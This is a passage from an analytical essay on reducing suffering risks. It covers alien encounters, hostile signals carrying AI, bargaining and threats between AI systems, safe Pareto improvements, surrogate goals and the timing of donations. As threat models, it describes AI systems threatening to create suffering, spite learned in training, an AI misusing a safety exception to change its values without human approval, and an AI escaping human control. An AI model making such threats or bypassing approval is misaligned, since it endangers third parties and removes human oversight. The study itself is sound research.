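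Aliens who learned that Earth's descendants cared about suffering could threaten them without conquering them, by threatening to create suffering in the aliens' own galaxies, where nobody could stop it. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, lists a version of this among the reasons why humanity's civilization might cause more suffering than others, since its enemies could target what it values. Whether such threats would benefit the aliens depends on what each side has committed to, as in conflicts between AI systems from Earth.

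Trade with aliens could reduce suffering. Suppose they run their mines with software that suffers, and redesigning it would cost them 0.1% of their output. Earth's descendants could offer them something worth 0.2% to redesign it, and both sides would be better off. But if a civilization is known to pay others to relieve suffering, they have a reason to create more so that they can be paid to stop. A general agreement on how both sides treat sentient beings would be safer than paying case by case, but each side would have to verify what happened across millions of the other's galaxies.

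An encounter could also let humanity stop aliens from causing suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that people who worry about how much suffering humanity might cause should also consider how much it might prevent, including suffering caused by aliens. It compares civilizations to people. A random person may well add to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it a great deal through advocacy. Intervening by force would face the same strong defences as any other invasion. It would be more realistic to bargain, or to settle a region before a crueller civilization can.

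### Who would settle the space we left empty?

Arriving first matters only if someone else would otherwise have come. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill puts the chance of aliens settling our region at roughly 50%. He thinks that this, combined with the chance of another species taking our place on Earth, could make preventing human extinction about 75% less valuable than it would be if the only alternative were an empty universe.

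Other estimates are higher. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes a calculation by Lukas Finnveden that uses the self-indication assumption. Finnveden expects aliens to have taken 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. Without us, aliens would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%. On these figures, our expansion would fill 3.5% of the reachable universe that aliens would otherwise occupy and 1.5% that would otherwise stay empty.

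In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché estimates that other civilizations would take at least 84% of the resources ours would have used. This figure depends on evidential decision theory, under which people treat their own choice as evidence about what others in the same position will choose. Followers of the theory give more weight to a universe crowded with civilizations because it contains more people in our exact position. Riché accepts that the figure may be badly wrong if we should consider only what our choices cause. He also quotes Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

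To see how replacement affects suffering, suppose that a civilization from Earth would settle 1,000 galaxies, that aliens would otherwise settle 840 of them, and that every civilization causes one unit of suffering per galaxy. Our expansion would then add 160 units, compared with 1,000 if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty. Reducing the suffering our civilization causes per galaxy by 16% would prevent as much suffering as stopping its expansion. If it caused only 0.8 units per galaxy, its expansion would reduce the total from 840 to 800.

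The more completely other civilizations would replace us, the less it matters whether Earth's civilization expands and the more it matters, by comparison, how it behaves. Riché similarly concludes that people who want a good future should give less priority to preventing extinction and more to ensuring that any civilization we create has good values.

### Is humanity better or worse than average?

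The comparison also depends on how humanity differs from the civilizations that would replace it. The Center for Reducing Suffering starts from an agnostic prior. If N civilizations cause a total amount of suffering S, and we know nothing that distinguishes ours from the rest, we should expect ours to cause S/N. This is an average, and individual civilizations could differ enormously, so humanity could still be one of the best or one of the worst.

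There are arguments for moving away from the prior in both directions. Riché quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and suggests that humans are unusually compassionate among animals, so they might be better than a random alien species. But Tomasik adds that minds modelled on ours may be more likely to suffer in ways we recognize. Riché also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and partly to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates.

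We know of only one species that might settle space, so none of this justifies much confidence. Selection for fast expanders may narrow the difference between civilizations, since it would favour indifference to suffering in all of them, whatever their ancestors were like.

The behaviour of Earth's civilization still matters. Even if it would be average without our efforts, we may be able to improve it, while we have no comparable way to improve civilizations that begin a billion light years away.

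### Would the leverage lie at launch?

A fund set up today would have almost no influence by the time of an encounter with aliens, even if it survived that long. If people alive today can affect such an encounter at all, they will do so through the systems that eventually carry Earth's civilization into space.

Those systems are important because of their distance from Earth. If they expand at half the speed of light and meet aliens after 500 million years, the meeting will take place 250 million light years from Earth, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Sending a message to Earth and getting a reply would take 500 million years, so the systems on the frontier would have to decide for themselves whether to attack, yield to a threat or offer a deal. Cook thinks the values, decision theory and commitments of the first artificial general intelligence may become locked in, and that altruists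 could influence its design to make conflict with aliens less likely.

The case for acting before launch is weaker if settlers at the frontier can receive new instructions. A message travels faster than the settlers, so it can leave long after them and still reach them before they meet the aliens.

| Speed of expansion | Time after launch when a message could still leave Earth and arrive before a meeting at 500 million years |
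|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 250 million years |
| 90% | 50 million years |
| 99% | 5 million years |

Even in the last row, our successors would have 5 million years to think about aliens before their final chance to send advice. At launch, the systems need to be able to accept genuine corrections, reject forged ones and avoid irreversible commitments in the meantime. These requirements are hard to meet, especially if rival groups launch their own probes and each wants to prevent the others from altering them. But meeting them is much easier than working out the best policy towards every possible alien civilization now.

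Someone might also try to influence whether a badly designed AI expands at all. Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. Their developers could remove this preference once they knew how to correct the systems reliably. If an AI with this preference escaped human control, it might not expand. Where aliens would settle space anyway, this would prevent suffering only if the AI was likely to cause more of it than they would.

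Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues for research into what aliens would value. He asks whether AI systems from different civilizations would cooperate or fight, whether we should prefer that humanity or aliens settle our region, and whether humanity should concentrate on something that aliens will neglect. The answers depend on the aliens' values. For example, if aliens cared more about suffering than our own AI did, a conflict that caused a great deal of it would be relatively unlikely.

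Buhler knew of nobody working on the subject. He thinks that predicting alien values is no harder than modelling how aliens spread, which researchers have already attempted, and that biologists who study how alien life might evolve have made a start. That seems optimistic, because Hanson and colleagues could check their model against when humanity appeared and the absence of visible aliens, while there is almost nothing to test a theory of alien ethics against.

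A commenter on Buhler's essay raised the more serious objection that any meeting would be between superintelligences, and the one descended from humanity would be much better than we are at inferring what aliens value. This is convincing for most of the questions, since we won't need the answers until long after such a system exists. But some of the answers affect choices we face earlier, such as how much priority to give to preventing extinction, or whether to let an AI make binding commitments about aliens before it has studied them. A little research on those choices is worthwhile, but there is no comparable reason to save money for the encounter.

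### A message could arrive sooner

A signal is the only form of alien contact that could plausibly matter this century. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes how a hostile civilization might use a message to take over a planet it could not quickly reach. A beacon would attract attention, and a series of pictures would teach a language. The message would then promise advanced technology and include plans for a simple computer and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI that pursued the senders' goals and turned Earth into another transmitter.

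The AI could not infect the internet by itself, so somebody would have to install it. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would easily find a volunteer if many people could download the message. They also argue that such messages would outnumber others because each success creates a new sender. They call this the most immediate risk from aliens, but limit it to the period between a civilization building computers and developing its own advanced AI. That period may be nearly over for us, according to recent forecasts. But an AI only slightly better than humans might still fail to recognize a trap designed by something far more capable.

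The main reason to think the risk is small is that the senders would have to be close enough for their signals to reach us but expanding too slowly to have arrived themselves. A civilization expanding at 99% of the speed of light would already occupy about 97% of the volume its light had reached. A slower one would leave more space where its signals arrive first, but then we should probably have noticed the regions it had changed. Cook cites a rough estimate of a 0.1–0.2% chance that the search for alien signals directly causes human extinction within 1,000 years. The chance of contact in Cook's own model is negligible, which looks reassuring by comparison. The model is less reassuring about aliens whose light is already reaching us and whom better telescopes might reveal.

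Turchin and Denkenberger see only a minuscule risk that our own transmissions will attract an invasion, which is the more familiar worry. Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has revealed the presence of life for hundreds of millions of years without provoking an attack. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that friendly aliens could help us avoid destroying ourselves, but he relies on the doubtful premise that cooperative civilizations almost certainly exist within 100 light years.

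A malicious message could lead to extinction, an AI that causes vast suffering, or an AI that does neither. This makes it a minor s-risk, and one that is unusually easy to take precautions against. Observatories and governments could agree in advance that nobody will publish or run a program received from space until people, and later much more capable AI systems, have examined it in isolation. A message from another galaxy would have been travelling for at least tens of thousands of years, and usually for millions, so waiting a few more decades would make little difference.

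## Can conflict among mature AI systems still be influenced later?

Aliens are unlikely to threaten Earth's descendants for hundreds of millions of years, but AI systems from Earth could threaten one another within decades. They might dispute who settles which stars, what values a shared successor should have, or whether one may run simulations that another finds abhorrent. A war over any of these would be pivotal only if training hadn't already settled how the systems would behave. To tell whether anyone could still change the outcome by then, we need to know why very capable agents would fight at all.

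### Why capable agents might still fight

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always an agreement both would have preferred. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why agents that maximize expected payoffs would ever fail to reach one.

Private information can lead even mature AI systems to war. Suppose two systems, A and B, are dividing 10 units of a resource, and a war would leave each with −10. A could settle for 5 or demand 8, which B will accept if B is weak but fight over if B is strong. If A is 90% sure that B is weak, demanding 8 is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 on average. That is more than 5, so A will make the demand and accept a one-in-ten chance of war. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would say the same. Showing A its weapons might teach A how to defeat them.

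AI systems may be able to avoid this problem in a way governments can't. Two systems could each make a copy of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the two sides need to know to reach a deal.

Agents may also fight because they can't bind themselves to keep the peace. A country whose rival is growing stronger may attack while it still can, even though both would prefer a treaty in which the rival promised never to exploit its strength. Two AI systems might solve this problem by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

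Neither solution helps when agents commit themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B must each commit to demanding either 6 or 4 of the 10 units before learning what the other has chosen. Each gets what it demands unless both demand 6, in which case they fight and each get −10. If the other side demands 6 with probability q, demanding 6 is worth 6(1 − q) − 10q, or 6 − 16q, on average, while demanding 4 always yields 4. Demanding 6 is therefore better whenever q is below 1/8. If each side is 90% sure that the other will demand only 4, both will demand 6 and fight.

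Such a clash needn't be catastrophic. A commenter on the 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents who each demand 51% but have committed to proportionate penalties. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each is left with a share x, then x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so both end up with 47%. That loss is tolerable, but agents can count on it only if both have chosen mild penalties.

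Even agents who sincerely want a fair deal can disagree about which deal is fair. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges imagines one side making a final offer of territory to another that, to avoid being exploited, has committed to refusing unfair offers. Psychologists have studied a harmless version in which one person proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students are usually 42–48%, but those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone who had learned that 25% was a normal offer could easily provoke someone who expected half. AI systems trained separately by different companies could differ in a similar way about what is fair.

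### How threats could create suffering on purpose

Suffering is a side effect of most wars, but an AI system could also threaten to cause it deliberately. Suppose system A cares about suffering and system B doesn't. B could threaten to create a vast number of minds in agony unless A gives up some territory. B gains nothing from the agony itself and would prefer never to carry out the threat. But A will yield only if it believes B, which gives B a reason to make backing down impossible, perhaps by building a successor that will carry out the threat automatically. If A then refuses, either because it thinks B is bluffing or because it had already committed never to give in, the suffering happens even though neither side wanted it.

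Threats can be worth making even if they usually fail. Let G be what B gains if A yields, c what it costs B to carry out the threat, and p the probability that A yields. The threat is worth pG − (1 − p)c to B, which is positive when

p > c / (G + c).

If B gains 6 when a threat succeeds and loses 1 when it has to carry one out, a success rate just above one in seven is enough to make threats worthwhile. At that rate, B would have to carry out almost six of every seven threats. The less B loses by creating suffering, the lower the success rate that makes threats worthwhile.

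A reputation for never yielding to threats would make them pointless, but only if the system making them learned of it before committing to carry them out. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, which makes incompatible commitments more likely. Clifton warns that AI systems able to make more credible commitments might threaten each other more often, which could increase the total losses from conflict.

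Spite would make all of this worse. Suppose A counts half of B's payoff against its own, so that a war is a net loss of only 5 for A. In the game with demands of 6 and 4, A will then demand 6 whenever it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below one in four, compared with one in eight without spite. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI would care only about harming another, but milder spite could arise in training. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its rivals, a system can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had begun to investigate whether training AI on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss leads to spiteful behaviour elsewhere, but had not yet published the work.

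### Would a superintelligence need our help?

The case for leaving s-risk work to superintelligence looks especially strong for bargaining. If humans in 2026 can find a way to avoid conflict, a system with far more knowledge of game theory could presumably find it too.

Torges replies that bargaining skill doesn't solve the underlying problem. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to nuclear war, yet they came close to fighting one. He doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it. If two agents disagree about how to divide something, they can negotiate over which standard of fairness to use. But each standard favours one of them, so they need a further standard for choosing between standards, and so on. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". The same problem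 arises with beliefs. Two systems may start with different assumptions about how often others bluff, perhaps because of random details of their training, and no rule of rationality determines whose assumptions are right.

This argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace, but it doesn't show that war is likely. Human negotiators could get stuck in the same regress, but they usually settle on a round number or an even split. Torges accepts that advanced systems might similarly reason their way to a standard both find acceptable. He denies only that training is certain to produce such systems.

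He also thinks that developers are better placed to prevent these conflicts than the systems they build, partly because developers know less. Suppose one standard would give A 6 units and B 4, and another would do the reverse. Systems that know this would each gain 2 units by getting the standard that favours them. Developers who can't tell which standard will favour their own system expect 5 from either, so they care only about choosing the same one and avoiding the −10 from choosing differently. People also tend to fear disasters more than they value small gains, which may make developers readier to settle.

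Developers could build a single system together or make their separate systems compatible, for example by agreeing on how to train them for negotiation. Either would be hard to arrange in a close race. The others can see and adapt to a clear leader's design, but companies that are level may each have to commit to a design before knowing what the others are doing. Unfortunately, a close race is also the most likely to produce several powerful systems. Developers might still arrive at compatible designs by accident, if early products kept clashing and each company adjusted its own until the clashes stopped.

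Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that early technical work is worthwhile only if AI systems would sometimes get into conflicts despite the losses. They could do so because they acquire the means to start a war before the means to prevent one, or because a spiteful system doesn't regard the conflict as much of a loss.

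In addition, ordinary alignment work must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing the risk. It would be insufficient if a system trying to do what its owner wanted could still make a rash, irreversible commitment that the owner would have rejected on reflection. A well-designed system would normally ask first, but in a crisis its owner might be too slow to respond or already dead. Alignment would be unnecessary if developers could make a system less dangerous in a conflict even after failing to give it the right goals. For example, even if they don't know what goals a training method will produce, they can still predict that rewarding systems for beating one another will encourage them to harm rivals.

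These conditions are plausible, and they support a fairly narrow research programme. Clifton and colleagues accept that much of the research can wait for aligned AI assistants, so human work is most valuable for preventing mistakes that might happen before then, such as a catastrophic commitment.

### Making disagreement less costly

Agents that can't be sure of reaching agreement could agree in advance to make failure less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced a way to do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they began with.

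Suppose A and B both demand 6 of the 10 units in 30% of their disputes, and each time this leads to a war worth −10 to each. They agree to keep making the same demands but to replace war with an outcome worth 0 to each, such as leaving the resource unused. Each gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average per dispute. They don't have to agree on what would be fair or on how often they would have clashed. If they would never have clashed, they lose nothing.

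Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with two countries that both want a desert full of oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, choose only whether to send a political leader to claim the desert, and treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. This new game has the same structure as the original, so the representatives should play it the same way. But if both send leaders, the result is rival claims and no war, which is actually worth 1 to each country. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, since a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

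The representatives have to treat a clash as if it were as bad as war, because otherwise making conflict less harmful would encourage higher demands. In the game with demands of 6 and 4, an agent should demand 6 if the chance that its rival will do so is below one in eight. If a clash is worth 0 instead of −10, that threshold rises to one in three. The following table assumes that each agent's chance of demanding 6 starts at the threshold, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium.

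| | War | Replacement, same demands | Replacement, new demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a clash to each | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that each demands 6 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of a clash | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| Average payoff to each | 4 | 4.16 | 4 |

If the agents adjust their demands, they lose the entire benefit and clash seven times as often.

This matters even more for suffering, because an SPI protects only the parties to the bargain. The replacement outcome might be just as bad for everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence and the other demands 80%, with the threat of a doomsday device if a demand is refused. They could agree that if talks fail, both will try to take over by force without using the device. Both would be better off, but their war could still cause great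 suffering. Suppose the original conflict would cause 1,000 units of suffering among third parties and its replacement would cause 200. If the agents clash as often as before, suffering falls by 80%. If they adjust their demands as in the last column of the table, it rises by about 40%.

Surrogate goals are the kind of SPI most relevant to deliberate suffering. A's designers could add to its real goals a goal of preventing something harmless, such as a simulation of clouds in Clifton's example. B can then threaten to simulate clouds instead of torturing anyone. If A is as likely to yield to this threat as to the original, and the new threat is slightly easier for B to carry out, B should prefer it. If A doesn't yield and B carries out the threat, B simulates clouds and no one is tortured. But B must be convinced that A will respond to both threats in the same way, and A must not refuse more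 often because the new threat is harmless.

Players can't always find an SPI. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a method in which the players first hold a symbolic contest by announcing moves that have no effect in themselves. They promise in advance what they will actually do after each possible result, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested this and other methods on 350,000 games with random payoffs. Changing the representatives' goals, as in the desert example, allowed an SPI in about 6% of games. Symbolic contests raised this to 9%, and to 46% if the players could also pay each other.

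In 71% of the games where contests with payments helped, however, only one player could gain, so the other had no incentive to take part. Payments also made it harder for players to agree on which SPI to use. Disputes between AI systems won't have random payoffs, so SPIs could be much more or less common in them.

### When would an agent accept such a deal?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each agent still needs a reason to adopt it. An agent might worry that a rival will demand more if the rival knows the agent has a safe fallback. The agents might also prefer different SPIs and fail to agree on one, which would recreate the original problem.

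DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that agents who can read each other's code may be able to overcome both difficulties. Each agent hands its decisions to a program that works roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it bargains as it would have anyway.
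2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the original result stands.

The main result is that, under certain assumptions, each agent does at least as well by using a program that accepts outcomes guaranteeing each side a minimum payoff, equal to the worst it could get from any efficient deal. A deal is efficient if neither side could gain without the other losing. The program gives the rival more than its minimum only if the rival would have received more anyway, so the rival has little reason to bargain harder.

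For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both people get 0. The worst either person could get from an efficient deal is 1, so the theorem guarantees each of them at least 1. But if two agents can divide 10 units in any way, the worst efficient deal for either is to get nothing, so the guarantee is 0, which is the value of the replacement outcome in the earlier example.

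A guarantee of 0 would rule out any war that both sides consider worse than surrender. It would also ensure that an agent that cares about suffering gets an outcome no worse, by its own standards, than surrender. But if neither side cares about suffering, the guarantee does nothing to prevent it.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarize the theorem's assumptions in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. The agents choose their programs independently, so neither can move first. Every commitment is perfectly credible. Both sides know each other's options and how much the other values every outcome, though Macé and colleagues expect the result could be extended to cases where they lack this information. Neither side expects the other to bargain harder in response to an offer to renegotiate. The theorem shows only that agents lose nothing by taking part,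 so they must also be willing to take part when they expect no gain.

Real AI systems may satisfy few of these conditions at first. The assumption of independent choice is especially doubtful, since much of the danger comes from agents trying to commit before their rivals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but its researchers have not yet checked this carefully. The Center also reports that one of the published algorithms should be changed because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The result is good evidence that self-interested agents could adopt SPIs, but much weaker evidence that they will.

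### What early choices could rule out

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on SPIs. The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help, but it is not overwhelmingly confident, because people or early AI systems might make that option unavailable by mistake.

Hasty commitments are the most obvious danger. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either sees the other's demand. Each could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an agent known to back down in that case gives its rival a reason to demand more, so each might make its commitment unconditional.

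Sensible safety rules could also have this effect. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. That exception could be dangerous, though, if an AI misused it to justify other changes.

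The order of decisions may also matter. If an agent knows that a surrogate goal will later protect it, it can make reckless demands now at less risk to itself, and its rivals may refuse to cooperate as a result. The Center is considering two standards for ruling out such demands. The first requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its rival refused to take part in the SPI. The second, stricter standard requires the demands the agent would have made if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a refusal, meets the first standard but fails the second. If the stricter standard is necessary, developers may have to give an AI its surrogate goal before it makes any other commitments about bargaining.

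The Center plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs when they would clearly help, or misunderstand them even after reading an explanation. It also plans to test whether models are overconfident about disputed questions, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents and more realistic simulated environments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni 2026) gives more detail on how to run them and which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad.

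The results are preliminary. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have published a brief report on how willing models are to make commitments. When the agenda came out, their informal impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though newer models may do better. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how well findings from today's models will apply to later ones. The tests are therefore more likely to provide examples that persuade AI companies to take the problem seriously than to predict how a superintelligence will bargain.

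Intervening could also make things worse. An AI trained to be cautious about all commitments might delay the ones that would have made an SPI possible. The Center has studied when attempts to promote SPIs could undermine them, and for now it focuses on narrow mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general. That seems wise, especially since Clifton, who helped develop much of this theory, came to doubt that anyone can tell whether work on s-risks reduces expected suffering.

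### A later decision or a late result?

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides a dispute into two phases. In the first, each agent limits what it can do later, for instance by promising never to accept less than half or by handing its decisions to a successor. This phase ends when each side knows the complete procedure the other has committed to follow. In the second, the agents carry out these procedures and either reach a deal or fight.

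The second phase can be pivotal even if altruists can no longer influence it. If two systems each demand 6 units with probability 1/8, nobody knows beforehand whether they will clash. But an altruist who arrives with money or good advice can't change what either system has already committed to do.

The main question is therefore when the first phase ends. It could end during the AI transition, because agents in a race have a reason to commit early, and training may give them fixed ideas about fairness before they can question them. Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might fail to use better methods of disclosure and commitment, and two of them apply mainly to this period. Early systems may be able to start a war before they can redesign themselves to be trustworthy, and those that could redesign themselves may fear falling behind while they do so.

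Clifton's remaining reason, which applies at any date, is that vast civilizations may be too complicated to inspect. The only way to learn how willing one is to fight may then be to run a resource-intensive simulation of it. Problems of trust could therefore persist long after the transition, for example between settlers of different stars. Mature systems could also postpone their final commitments. In the 2026 model, an agent can make a few general promises early on and choose its full procedure only after it has thought more or developed better ways of proving its intentions. If most powerful systems do this, the way they handle conflict could remain undecided for a long time.

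People outside those systems would still have little influence over them. Two superintelligences wouldn't need a charity's money, and they would know more about bargaining than its advisers. The main exception is a world in which aligned AI systems still take instructions from human owners who haven't yet decided what risks to run or which threats to make. Someone the owners trusted could persuade them to rule out threats of torture, or to insist that any replacement for war also spare third parties. An AI-enforced treaty could give outsiders another opportunity if its members had to renew it periodically.

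The best opportunities will more likely come before the systems mature, while developers are still deciding how to train them and no system has made a binding commitment. Not every question needs immediate work, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk is preparing to leave some of its theoretical problems to AI research assistants, which could make a modest reserve of money more useful in a few years than it is today. But the reserve would have to be spent before any conflict, while developers could still use the answers.

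## Could saved resources do more later than spending now?

Someone with money for reducing s-risks can spend it during the AI transition or keep it for a later moment. Saving prevents more suffering if

q × s × G × L(later) > L(now).

Here q is the chance that the outcome is still open when the later moment arrives, and s is the chance that the resources survive until then with their purpose intact. War, expropriation, bad investments and trustees with other priorities all lower s. G is the growth of the savings divided by the growth in the price of influence, meaning what it costs to gain a given amount of sway over the outcome. L(now) is the leverage of a unit spent today. L(later) is the leverage a unit would have at the later moment if the outcome were open and influence cost what it costs now. (Any later rise in price belongs in G, so that it counts only once.)

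Suppose q is 0.3, s is 0.5 and G is 1. Their product is 0.15, so saving is better only if L(later) is more than about 6.7 times L(now). The threshold is this high because the inputs are multiplied together, even though none of them is especially pessimistic. If q and s were both 0.8 and G were still 1, the threshold would be about 1.6 times L(now).

A 6.7-fold gap is quite possible. In the toy example that introduced leverage, hardly anyone was competing to influence moment B, and a unit spent there did a hundred times as much good as a unit spent at moment A. But if a thousand rivals start competing at B before the savings are spent, G falls sharply and the advantage disappears.

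Investment growth helps make up the difference only if it outpaces the price of influence. At 5% a year, money multiplies by 4.3 in 30 years. If the price of influence stays the same, G is 4.3 and the required gap in leverage shrinks from 6.7 to about 1.5. If the price also rises by 5% a year, G is 1 and the required gap stays at 6.7.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has done the most to develop the idea of patient philanthropy, which he explains in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …*. He starts by observing that most people care more about the near future than the distant future, so they will pay extra to have things soon. Anyone who cares equally about all times can wait instead and buy influence over later times cheaply.

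He gives the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying outright, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards effectively costs about 10% of the full price. If the same ratio holds for the next century, the right to it from year 200 onwards costs about 1%.

Trammell notes that American shares returned over 7% a year on average in the past century. At that rate, money doubles about every decade and multiplies by roughly a thousand in a hundred years. He accepts that doing good may become more expensive, but any reasons for spending now have to outweigh that factor of a thousand. Like MacAskill, he expects later donors to know more and some later moment to be more pivotal than the present.

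Trammell's working paper *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) adds a strategic reason to wait. When several people fund the same public good and some are more patient than others, the patient ones spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later, at least in the simplest settings. For example, if a patient donor gives $1 million to a research institute this year, an impatient donor who was going to support it anyway might give $1 million less. The patient donor would then have achieved little, and would have done better to save the money for the years after the impatient donor's runs out.

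This reasoning works for causes that plenty of impatient donors already support. Very few people fund work on s-risks, so if a patient donor holds back, the work may not happen. Baumann considers this perhaps the strongest argument against waiting. The field may never again be as neglected as it is now, and the first dollars usually go to the best projects.

Trammell's own test for when to spend also weakens the case for saving through the AI transition. When Covid-19 arrived, he advised patient donors to keep waiting, because most of the damage would occur within a few years and governments were already spending heavily on the pandemic. He thought they should hold their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to make more difference. If the AI transition settles even part of the long-run future, it is more likely to be such a crisis than almost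 anything else in the next few centuries.

### Risk and interest rates

Baumann is more sympathetic to saving resources than most people who work on s-risks, because he expected the worst s-risks to come later. But he warned against comparing investments by their expected returns. A risk-averse donor should instead compare their certainty equivalents, the guaranteed returns that the donor would find just as attractive.

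Baumann models each year's growth as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let γ measure risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 means that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Then

certainty equivalent = exp(μ + (1 − γ)σ²/2) − 1.

| Investment | Risk aversion, γ | Expected return | Certainty equivalent |
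|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (μ = 0.03, σ = 0.2) | 1 | 5.1% | 3% |
| Shares with borrowing that doubles the stake (μ = 0.02, σ = 0.4) | 0.5 | 10.5% | about 6% |

Over 30 years, money grows 4.5-fold at the expected return in the first row, but only 2.5-fold at the certainty equivalent. For a cautious donor, adjusting for risk therefore cuts the growth factor by nearly half, even before accounting for the price of influence.

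How cautiously a donor should invest depends partly on when the money would be useful. A world war could wipe out a portfolio of shares just when there was most to do. In a long period of peace and prosperity, the portfolio would do well, but charities might already have plenty of money. Baumann also mentions a reason to take more risk, which is that if AI makes the economy grow much faster, savings and the opportunities to use them might increase together. He leaves open which effect is larger.

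Baumann thought that low interest rates also cast doubt on part of Trammell's argument. If impatient people dominate the market, they should have to pay patient lenders high interest, yet in 2020 safe investments arguably earned less than inflation. Michael Dickens, who has written about the timing of donations, replied that rates might rise, so the long-run average could still be high enough to justify saving. Baumann answered that investors didn't seem to expect this. Thirty-year rates were only 1–2%, and a hundred-year Austrian bond paid 0.88%, which would turn $1 into about $2.40 by the end of its term. Dickens then pointed out that patient donors might wait for hundreds or even thousands of years, and Baumann agreed that their horizon could be much longer than a bond's.

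Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, so Dickens was right that a low rate in one year is weak evidence. His appeal to very long horizons is less convincing. As Baumann had already noted, a 200-year return is ten 20-year returns multiplied together, so investors who plan only a few decades ahead are enough to keep rates down for everybody. In any case, on the forecasts discussed earlier, someone saving for the first interstellar launches might wait between 14 and 84 years, and ordinary investors are patient enough to be serious competition over that period.

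### What happens to the price of influence?

For some causes, we can estimate how fast the price rises. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* considers giving cash to poor people, which does less good per dollar as they become richer. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while incomes at the top of the world's poorest tenth have grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35. If both rates continued for 30 years, G would be about 2.1 and saving would look good.

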